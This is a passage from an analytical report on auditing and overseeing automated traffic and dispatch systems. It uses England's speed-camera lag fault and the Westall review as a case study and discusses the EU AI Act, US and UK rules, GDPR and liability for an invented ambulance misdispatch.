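Missed incidents are much harder to sample. The invented network from the testing section has 1,000 camera views and three missed incidents a day. If each lasts ten minutes, only 30 of the day's 1.44 million camera-minutes show a missed incident, or one in 48,000. Reviewers would have to watch about 2,400 hours of randomly chosen video to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

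Auditors should start with the times when a miss is most likely. They can find these in the patrol and telephone records that testers use, in alerts that the software suppressed, and in moments when one sensor reported something and another did not. A small random sample of quiet footage is also worth watching, because it is the only part of the audit that does not depend on a person or system having already noticed a problem.

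### Control charts and drift

Drift is a gradual change in performance, for example as vegetation grows in front of a radar. A control chart separates it from chance variation. Suppose reviewers check 400 alerts every week and usually find that 5% are false. The standard deviation of the weekly figure is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

Engineers normally put the limits three standard deviations either side of the average, here at 1.7% and 8.3%. A week outside those limits calls for an investigation, even when the figure is low, because the reviewers may have become careless.

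This chart catches sudden failures but is slow to detect small changes. If the false share rises from 5% to 7%, each week has about a 14% chance of crossing the upper limit, so detection takes seven weeks on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small excesses. With 20 false alerts expected a week, the reviewer subtracts 24 from each week's count, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. A total above 12 triggers an investigation. If four weeks bring 27, 29, 26 and 31 false alerts, the total goes 3, 8, 10, 17 and triggers an investigation in the fourth week, although no single week exceeded the ordinary chart's limit of 33. The CUSUM chart detects a rise to 7% in about four weeks on average.

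If nothing has changed, either chart produces a false alarm only once in eight to ten years. But an authority with 154 sites and a separate ordinary chart for each would get a false alarm every three or four weeks, so it should check a second sample before reacting.

### England's speed camera fault

A small error in England's motorway speed cameras persisted for years even though people were checking the system. On a smart motorway, MIDAS or an operator changes the speed limit, and the camera must apply the limit shown on the sign. It uses a fixed rule that compares a vehicle's speed with that limit. National Highways uses a camera model called HADECS3X, whose name comes from "Highways Agency Digital Enforcement and Compliance System".

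After an upgrade of the cameras began in 2019, there was sometimes a lag of around ten seconds between camera and sign, according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. If the limit rises from 50 to 60 mph and a driver speeds up to 60 at once, a camera still applying the old limit records an offence. Under the national guidelines that Kent Police follow, 60 mph in a 50 limit is enough for a speed awareness course, while action in a 60 limit starts at 68 mph.

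National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) reports about 2,650 wrong activations among more than 6 million since 2021, or about one in 2,300 and fewer than two a day. The total covers only part of the period since the upgrade, and the company was still checking the years back to 2019. However, some of the drivers never received a penalty, because the police do not pursue every activation.

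The fault affected 154 cameras. They included every variable speed camera on the smart motorways, according to Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction*. Ministers said the cameras covered 0.2% of England's roads, which is true but makes the problem sound minor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The camera upgrade begins |
| January 2025 | Avon and Somerset Police tell National Highways about one case on the M5 |
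| 10 September 2025 | National Highways informs the Department for Transport |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | National Highways has its supplier stop sending variable speed data to the police |
| 15 December 2025 | National Highways tells the public |
| 13 October 2026 | The fix is still in testing |
| 17 November 2026 | The government publishes an independent review and announces that the cameras have lost their approval |

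The autumn 2025 dates come from transport minister Lightwood's statement to Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*. According to the statement, ministers stayed silent for two months after the pause because they did not want to weaken confidence in the cameras, and perhaps change how people drove, before they had an approved solution.

The remedy affected far more people than the fault did. The National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel prosecutions in progress whether or not the lag had played a part. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and police dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions, although most of these drivers had probably been speeding.

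### The Westall review and the end of the cameras

The Department for Transport appointed Tracey Westall, one of its non-executive directors, to find out what had gone wrong. Her review found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem between the first report and the public announcement, according to the journalist Ames (2026) in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*.

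The review found that National Highways made limited use of data and wrongly assumed that it knew the cause and scale of the fault, which it first thought affected only one site on the M5. The company did not listen to some people who spoke up, its response lacked pace and a clear owner, and staff did not follow its crisis procedures. The review also criticised a "limited strategic understanding of technology" and concluded that senior leaders had been too slow to take charge.

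In December 2025, National Highways announced a "data check" that would prevent further wrong prosecutions. Ten months later, the roads minister said only that the solution was "undergoing thorough testing" (Ames, 2026, *Speed camera go-slow continues*). The testing then revealed a possible second fault, also dating from the 2019 upgrade, in how the cameras activate in certain circumstances.

The Home Office decided to revoke the cameras' type approval, the certification that allows a court to accept a camera's record as evidence. Jervis (2026) says in *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* that this makes them unusable for catching speeding drivers. National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement.

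### The human checks before each fine

The police had been checking these cases by hand all along. The Home Office handbook requires an operator to verify each record before it can leave the police viewing system, and the government's guidance page, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, states that police examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute.

Greater Manchester Police (2025) wrote that staff examine every camera offence and compare the vehicle and its number plate with the national police database. Kent Police said its staff view each offence they download, confirm the speed by a second method, and consider whether a prosecution would succeed. A manager spot-checks the cases they cancel, and a senior officer samples decisions to prosecute. Kent does not process every activation from National Highways' cameras. It processes an agreed minimum of 250–300 a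 month for each scheme, then takes more cases only as capacity allows, choosing speeding cases at random.

These checks can catch a misread number plate or a wrong speed, but the lag caused a different error: the vehicle and its speed were recorded correctly, and the speed limit was wrong. To notice that, staff needed an independent record of what the sign had displayed at that second. When asked about a camera on the M1, Bedfordshire Police replied that they do not control variable limits or keep records of how often the limits change, and referred the questioner to National Highways.

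The Home Office rules require "direct evidence" of the enforced limit in each record, along with the time since it was set. This should help if the evidence comes from the sign itself, for example in a photograph. If it comes from the camera's late information, it will repeat the mistake. The handbook dates from December 2022, three years after the upgrade began, so it does not prove that these cameras' records met its requirements.

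Routine technical checks had a similar gap. The transport minister Lord Hendy told Parliament that enforcement cameras are audited, but that this fault came from "the interaction of two systems" (Hansard, 2026). Annual calibration tests how accurately a camera measures speed, so a camera that measures 60 mph perfectly can pass whether it is enforcing a limit of 50 or 60 mph.

### How an audit could have found it

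If about one in 2,300 activations is wrong, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 36% chance of containing at least one error. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to check about 6,800. They would also have to recognise the error, which police staff who had the same record apparently did not do for years.

The lag could produce a wrong activation only shortly after a limit changed, so an audit for these errors can be restricted to activations in that period. Nobody has published how many there are, but on any plausible assumption this leaves auditors with much less to check.

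| Activations sampled | Share that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| All 6 million | 0.04% | About 6,800 |
| Just after a change, if these are 5% of the total | 0.9% | 338 |
| Just after a change, if these are 1% of the total | 4.4% | 67 |

An auditor could choose this group without knowing about the fault. When two devices must hold the same information and that information changes, an obvious time to check for a mismatch is just after a change. For the same reason, an auditor could check radar alerts raised just after an operator clears a sign, or dispatches made while an ambulance crew is changing shift.

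Checking every sign change would be better than checking a sample. Software can compare when each sign changed with when its camera switched to the new limit, even if nobody was speeding. According to Lightwood's statement, the delay occurred only rarely, so a few test changes on the day of the upgrade could easily have missed it, while a comparison of every change over several weeks would probably have caught it.

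A control chart would have been little use here, because if the fault arrived with the upgrade, the chart's baseline would have included the faulty error rate from the start. Charts for individual cameras would have shown even less, since 2,650 errors at 154 cameras come to about 17 each in nearly five years. Irish police had a more concentrated problem. Cunningham (2026) reported in *C&AG* that more than 2,700 speeding offences were invalidated because of faults in just two fixed cameras. A separate chart for each device can reveal errors on that scale at a single site, if reviewers can recognise them.

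Complaints are another source of cases. In October 2021 a driver reported on the company's public reporting site that an M4 camera had flashed at 60 mph while every sign displayed 60, and asked whether the cameras and signs were out of sync (National Highways' *Speed camera flashing at advertised speed* (2021)). Nobody has linked this complaint to the lag, and a flash does not prove that the camera recorded an offence. But comparing the sign and camera logs for that minute would have taken little work. A second driver added a similar report to the page in February 2026, although the site does not forward such additions to the company.

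### Who reviews, and what happens next

Reviewers should not judge their own decisions or software they helped to tune. They should look at the evidence before they learn what the system did, for the same reason an approver should. Two people should review part of the sample separately, because frequent disagreement between them means the rules for what counts as an error are unclear.

The results need consequences that managers have agreed beforehand. The deadlines below are suggestions for a control room.

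| Finding | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One error that injured somebody or easily could have | Stop the automatic action or require approval wherever the same conditions occur | One hour |
| The same error at a second site | Assume a shared fault and go back to the previous software version | Same day |
| A control chart crosses its limit | Review a second sample, and require approval if it confirms the change | One week |
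| A credible complaint from outside | Compare the logs for that case and for similar cases at other sites | One week |
| Logs missing for more than 2% of cases | Count the missing cases as errors until somebody explains them | One month |

The complaint rule might have made the biggest difference in England. Checking other sites after the first warning in January 2025 would have tested the assumption that the fault was confined to one place on the M5. Instead, ministers learned about nine months later that the fault was national.

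Returning to human approval helps only if the approver can see the error. In England a person was already approving each case, so the right response was to stop the flow of data. National Highways did this four days after ministers heard that the problem was national. Stopping automatic warning signs may be more dangerous than showing a few false warnings, so it might be better to lower speed limits and send patrols until engineers find the fault.

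Before an action becomes automatic again, reviewers should repeat the test in the conditions that caused the trouble. If a fault appears only right after a limit change, a sample of 299 ordinary cases without an error would not show that it has been fixed.

The frequency of reviews matters as much as their size. If a new fault makes 5% of decisions wrong, a review of 59 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision. A team that reviews 60 decisions a week will probably see the fault within days, while a team that reviews 3,000 every January could take nearly a year.

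### Using AI to review more cases

Software can watch far more footage than people can. That makes it useful for enlarging small samples, such as those in England's radar tests.

Comparing the records of two detectors can also provide an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose the radar finds 85 stopped vehicles, the video software finds 90, and 78 are on both lists. The radar found 78 of the video's 90, which suggests that it detects about 87% of stops. Dividing the radar's 85 by that rate gives about 98 stops in all. The two lists together contain 97, so both detectors missed about one stop. The method assumes that the two fail independently. If fog hides cars from the cameras and reduces the radar's range, both will miss the same stops, and the estimate will be too low.

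People still have to check the AI reviewer, and a small sample gives less assurance than it seems. Suppose the software examines 100,000 clips and flags 400 as possible errors. People check all 400, plus 299 of the others, and find no errors in the 299. They can be 95% confident that the software missed errors in fewer than 1% of the 99,600 clips it passed, but that could still be nearly 1,000 clips. To lower that limit to about 100, they would have to check about 3,000 of the unflagged clips and find no errors.

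An AI reviewer should also come from a different developer than the detector and use different evidence. A model trained on the same images will tend to make the same mistakes, and the agreement between the two will look like confirmation.

### Objections to relying on audits

An audit cannot prevent harm that happens before it. The number of wrong actions is roughly the number per day multiplied by the days it takes to find and stop the fault. At about 1.5 a day, around 400 of England's 2,650 wrong activations would have come after the first warning and the rest before it. Frequent, well-targeted audits could therefore have prevented most of them.

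How much this matters depends on whether the authority can repair the harm. It can refund a fine and remove penalty points. It is harder to compensate drivers whose insurance became more expensive for reasons the insurer won't explain, or those who lost their licences and then their jobs, whose cases Lord Young of Cookham raised in the Lords debate. Nobody can undo a collision caused by a false lane closure. Audit alone suits actions such as displaying warning signs, where each mistake does little harm, and decisions that come too fast for anybody to approve. For an action that could kill somebody the first time it fails, audit should only supplement approval or built-in limits.

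Auditors can also miss a rare disaster in any sample of realistic size. Showing that no more than one action in 100,000 goes badly wrong would take about 300,000 reviews that found no such failure. The learned speed controller in Tennessee made about 35 million decisions in six months. An error that affected one decision per million would have happened about 35 times, and a random sample of 3,000 decisions would have had a 0.3% chance of including one. Auditors are more likely to find such errors if they replay rare conditions and review every serious outcome and near miss, such as a stopped car that the radar reported only after two minutes. Audits still cannot prove that a disaster will not happen, so the Tennessee controller also has written limits that apply to every decision.

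Auditors may not be independent either. Westall was a director of the department that owns National Highways. The terms of her review, set out in the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026), gave her staff from the department and required weekly progress updates. The review covered how National Highways handled the fault and supervised its suppliers, but not how the department or the Home Office had performed. Her findings were still severe, so such a connection does not always produce a lenient report. But it does make it less likely that anybody examined the Home Office's part in approving the cameras.

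The usual auditor is an external regulator. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), for example, asked National Highways for proof that its radar had improved, which the company had little reason to volunteer. In Ireland, the state's auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported the invalid speeding offences. But regulators work within a remit. ORR's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the SRN* (2026), published while Westall's review was under way, excluded the camera fault from its scope. An authority should check that somebody outside it has both the remit and the raw logs to examine each automatic action, including the links between different organisations' systems.

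Finally, managers may ignore what an audit finds. National Highways received the January 2025 warning but responded too slowly. Fixed triggers and deadlines help because managers then have to justify not acting. Publishing the findings also helps. The president of the AA, a British motoring organisation, used published test results to complain that a third of the tested radar schemes had missed the standard, Highways reported.

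The strongest protection is an outside body that can withdraw permission, as the Home Office eventually did. But the withdrawal leaves 154 sites without a working enforcement camera, and drivers who know this may take less notice of the limits. Lightwood promised extra traffic officers and listed mobile cameras and police patrols as other ways to enforce limits. An authority should have substitutes like these ready before an audit forces it to switch a system off, or it will be tempted to leave a faulty one running.

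## What the law requires and who answers for errors

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of automatic traffic and dispatch systems. It sorts AI systems by purpose, and most of its duties apply to those it calls "high-risk". Most of these duties start on 2 December 2027 for new systems of the kinds discussed here. The Act governs how organisations build, sell and supervise a system, while other laws cover compensation for people harmed by the system's mistakes.

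### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and its introduction excludes software that just follows rules people wrote. It would probably not cover a queue detector like England's MIDAS but would cover a learned controller like the one in Tennessee, although both set speed limits without human approval.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Another covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priority. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples, which the table below applies to the systems discussed so far. The guidelines are not binding. In its guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the software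 vendor Secure Privacy expects the final version by the end of 2026.

| Learned system | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Changes traffic signals or speed limits | High-risk, if the state has designated the road operator as critical |
| Detects stopped cars and only alerts an operator | Unclear |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering any change | Not high-risk |
| Listens to emergency calls and flags possible cardiac arrests | High-risk |
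| Transcribes emergency calls | Not high-risk |
| Sends an ambulance when a camera detects a crash | High-risk |
| Sends a tow truck | Probably not high-risk, unless national law treats towing as an emergency service |

A high-risk system stays high-risk when a human approver is added. The Commission would classify software that flags life-threatening calls as high-risk even when the call taker makes every decision. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the software does a narrow or preparatory task, such as interpreting flood forecasts for a commander who decides where to place crews.

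The unclear case in the table is the most common type of incident detection. The draft guidelines count AI as a safety component if it detects situations that may directly lead to physical harm, which seems to include a car stopped in a live lane. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, excludes software that warns an electricity control room of a coming fault, partly because the software only informs the operator. By that reasoning, a detector could become high-risk when somebody connects it to a warning sign.

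The draft also concentrates on protecting infrastructure, whereas a stopped-vehicle warning protects people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since changed the definition of a safety component to one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. An automatic stopped-vehicle warning fits that definition well. A detector that only alerts an operator probably fits it too if the control room has stopped searching its cameras, because a failure would then leave drivers unprotected.

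The Commission's condition that a state must have designated the road operator as critical is also open to challenge. In the text of Annex III on artificialintelligenceact.eu, "critical" comes before "digital infrastructure" but not before "road traffic", though the entry's heading, "Critical infrastructure", supports the Commission. If the Commission is right, the same controller could be high-risk on one country's motorways but not on another's. Operators need not tell suppliers about their designation, so outsiders may be unable to find out which rules apply.

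### Duties of the supplier and the user

The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". A road authority that develops its own software, or substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought, takes on the provider's duties as well.

| Subject | Supplier | Road operator or ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
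| Logs | Make the system record events automatically, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, watch for problems, and suspend use if the system may present a risk to health, safety or rights |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases | Tell the supplier at once, then the authorities |

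A serious incident includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a patient dies because software sent the ambulance elsewhere, the death could therefore count, even though the software never handled that patient's call. The supplier must report a death within ten days and such a disruption within two. Near misses do not have to be reported, so an authority that wants to learn from them needs its own audit.

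Six months of logs would also be too little to trace a fault like the one in England's speed cameras, which lasted for years.

Under the Act, a public ambulance service must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses high-risk dispatch software, and people significantly affected by the service's decisions can ask for an explanation of the software's role. Neither requirement applies to road traffic systems. Breaking the Act's main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides how far it will fine public authorities.

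### Does Article 14 require approval of every decision?

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article's general rules do not require anyone to approve an action beforehand.

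One paragraph of the law does require approval for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers applied this approval rule to only one use, which is strong evidence that they did not intend it for every high-risk system.

The Commission's examples support the same conclusion, though less clearly. One is a wildfire system that automatically triggers the dispatch of crews. The Commission treats it as high-risk, so it is legal if it meets the requirements. But the Commission also describes the system as supporting human decisions without replacing them, so the example does not establish how much the software may do alone.

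Audit alone is harder to reconcile with Article 14, because the article calls for oversight during use and a reviewer who finds a mistake a month later cannot override it. The article also lets a person disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", a phrase that is difficult to interpret. On a strict reading, somebody must have a realistic chance to correct each action, which is not possible with a controller that makes two decisions a second. On a looser reading, it is enough that operators can watch the road, lower the maximum speed limit for a stretch and switch the controller off. The looser reading is more plausible, because the article requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

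Supervised automation backed by audit therefore looks lawful, provided the supervision works. If software sends an ambulance and gives an operator 60 seconds to cancel, but the operator usually needs five minutes to get to the case, the cancel button provides little effective oversight.

Technical standards should eventually make this more precise, since a supplier that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching duty. Europe's standards bodies have been drafting one on human oversight, but the work is late. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in how these bodies develop such standards. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Article 14, which its draft on classification does not cover.

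### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New road safety or dispatch system listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
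| Older high-risk system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Other older high-risk system | Only after a significant design change |

Serious-incident reporting for Annex III systems also starts on 2 December 2027, according to Latvia's central bank (bank.lv). The later date of August 2028 may apply to triage software that is also a medical device.

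"Older" refers to the system's model, not the individual unit. A supplier that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling the same unchanged design in 2029 under the old terms. A private motorway company could then use such a system indefinitely, while a system intended for public authorities would have to comply by August 2030.

Learned systems may lose this exemption sooner because their developers keep releasing new versions, as in Tennessee. A corrected lane map would probably not be a significant change in design, but a newly trained model that chooses different speed limits might be. An authority should ask the supplier to state in the contract which updates would trigger the full duties.

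### American federal and state rules

In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, sets rules for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it controls safety-critical functions of emergency services or traffic control systems. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. The memorandum does not require human approval of each action, and it does not bind the states and cities that run most American roads and ambulance services.

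State policies can be stricter, at least as written. Egge and colleagues found that nearly all statewide AI policies require a "human in the loop", and they interpret this as a ban on AI making real-world decisions without human review and approval. By November 2025, 30 states and Washington, D.C., had binding policies, and nine of those states also required central approval or review before agencies could adopt some or all AI tools. Three states had only non-binding guidance and 17 had no statewide policy, although some of their transport departments had written their own. Florida's, for example, requires a human in the loop.

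A rule requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes fits traffic control badly. Georgia's definition of AI includes any machine that makes decisions for goals set by people. If such a rule used that definition, somebody might have to approve each change of an adaptive traffic light. Tennessee avoids this problem because its statewide policy covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, so it does not cover the speed controller on Interstate 24. The policy may therefore impose more checks on a chatbot that drafts a press release than on software that sets speed limits.

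Egge and colleagues describe liability for AI-assisted decisions as "largely uncharted territory". Many states also protect emergency call centres from ordinary negligence claims, so an injured patient may have to prove something worse than carelessness.

### Britain's road regulator

Britain has no general AI statute. The Office of Rail and Road monitors National Highways under the Infrastructure Act 2015. It can demand improvements and impose fines if the company breaks its obligations under its licence or the government's road investment strategy. This role allowed the regulator to question the radar results, but it does not approve each detector before use. The Home Office has a stronger power over speed cameras and used it to revoke their approval.

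The British arrangement is flexible because the regulator can examine a fixed rule and a learned model in the same way. Its weakness is that a company does not need outside approval before a system goes live. The stopped-vehicle radar could therefore start changing signs before its first national test, and it failed that test.

### When data protection law reaches a dispatch

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person when software makes them without human involvement. It applies only if the decision uses personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person.

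If radar detects a stationary object and software turns on a warning sign, the software has not made a decision about an identifiable person. The same is normally true if the software sends an ambulance to the object's location. It does make such a decision when it ranks callers by their symptoms, voices or medical histories. Being placed behind other callers can have a significant effect on somebody who needs an ambulance, and European data protection authorities give access to health services as an example of such an effect.

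Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automatic decisions with explicit consent, when a contract requires them, or under a law with suitable safeguards. Such decisions may use health data only if the person consents explicitly or the decision serves a substantial public interest on the basis of law. Article 22 has no separate exception for saving a life. The GDPR lets an ambulance service use health data to save somebody who cannot consent, but this does not by itself allow software to make the decision alone. A service that wants to rank patients automatically should therefore find out whether national law authorises it.

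Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply if an operator clicks "accept" on every ranking. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on the score. A court could apply the same reasoning to a priority score that dispatchers almost always follow.

Britain relaxed its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for health data, and a decision still counts as automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement. These safeguards suit a refused loan better than a late ambulance, because contesting a ranking afterwards is of little use to a patient who needed immediate help.

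### An ambulance sent to an empty road

In an invented case, a machine-learning detector reports a crash on a motorway at 2:10 a.m., and dispatch software automatically sends the only nearby ambulance. The supposed crash is ten minutes from the ambulance station. At 2:12 somebody calls about a man who has collapsed five minutes from the station in the opposite direction. The duty operator, who has six other alerts waiting and a camera that faces the wrong way, does not cancel the first trip. The crew reaches an empty road at 2:20, searches for three minutes, turns back and reaches the man at 2:38 to find him dead.

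If the ambulance had stayed at the station, it would have arrived at 2:17. If somebody had redirected it at 2:12, it would have needed two minutes to drive back and five to reach the patient, arriving at 2:19. The false alert made two minutes of delay unavoidable, and the failure to redirect the crew added another 19 minutes. Investigators who looked only at the detector would miss the cause of most of the delay.

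| Party | What it controlled | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The detector and its instructions | Known faults, test results, warnings to customers |
| Road operator | The cameras and the alerts it passed on | Repair records, false alerts at the same site |
| Ambulance service | The dispatch rules and staffing | Who approved automatic use of the last ambulance, and whether crews could be redirected |
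| Duty operator | The response to this case | Time available, other cases waiting, what the screen showed |

**The supplier** could face a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but does not have to prove negligence. One false alert does not show a defect, since every detector produces some. The claim would be stronger if the supplier knew that the model reported shadows as crashes and had not told its customers. It would also be stronger if the product failed to meet a relevant safety requirement in the AI Act, because a court can then presume that the product was defective.

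**The road operator** would rely on the distinction in English law between failing to help and making matters worse. In a 2024 case about a fatal crash on black ice, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the police do not normally owe drivers a duty to protect them from a danger the police did not create. A road operator that misses a crash could use a similar defence. That defence is less convincing when the operator's own false report diverts an ambulance from someone else, particularly if the site had a record of false reports.

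**The ambulance service** seems the most exposed, because it let software send the last vehicle on one unconfirmed alert and had no reliable way to redirect it. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after a woman with asthma waited about 40 minutes for no good reason. The court noted that no other patient had needed the ambulance, and that its decision might have been different if patients had been competing for scarce vehicles. The service in the invented case could argue that it faced such a conflict, since the crash looked real when the software sent the crew. The earlier decision to automate the dispatch is more open to criticism, because managers had months to consider it.

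The duty operator would be negligent only if a reasonably competent person in the same position would have acted differently. Even then, the employer would normally pay the damages, because employers are liable under English law for mistakes that staff make in the course of their work.

The family might still receive nothing for the death. An English court would ask whether prompt help would more likely than not have saved the man. In the survival model used in the dispatch section, 49% of cardiac arrest patients live if resuscitation starts immediately. If that average were the only evidence, the claim would fail even if the delay had cut his chance of survival almost to zero. French courts can compensate people for the lost chance. Since a serious error can go unpunished because nobody can prove that it caused a particular patient's death, an authority should not treat a lack of successful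 claims as evidence that its dispatch rules are safe.

Data protection law would probably not help the dead man's relatives either. The software sent the ambulance in response to a road image, without using his data. If it had then ranked the second call below the supposed crash without human involvement, they would have a better argument that it had made an automated decision about him. However, the GDPR itself does not protect the data of the dead.

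### The operator who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that people often blame the human nearest to an automated system for failures they could barely control. She compared this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her argument is a more specific version of Green's warning about human oversight.

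After an error, the employer may pay the damages while the operator loses a job or professional registration or, in rare cases, goes to prison. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. American accident investigators had found the driver was looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

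That case also shows the limit of Elish's objection. The driver had a clear task and could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. If operators never answered for anything, an authority would have no fair way to deal with one who ignored alerts all night. Responsibility should depend on whether a competent person in the operator's position could have noticed the error and stopped it.

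In the invented case, the logs could settle this. Six waiting alerts at 1.5 minutes each would take nine minutes to handle, but the operator had two minutes before the second call came in. The camera was facing the wrong way, so even an immediate look might have shown nothing. If managers had already seen cases expire unanswered on ordinary nights, they could have predicted the failure, and the operator could hardly have prevented it.

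The AI Act helps operators somewhat by requiring the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. London's ambulance service did the reverse in 1992 when it told staff to use only the computer's allocations. An authority should name the manager who accepts the dispatch rules, the staffing level and the time allowed for cancellation, and record that person's reasons before the system goes live. It should also guarantee that an operator who switches off automatic dispatch in good faith will not face discipline if the alert turns out to be real.
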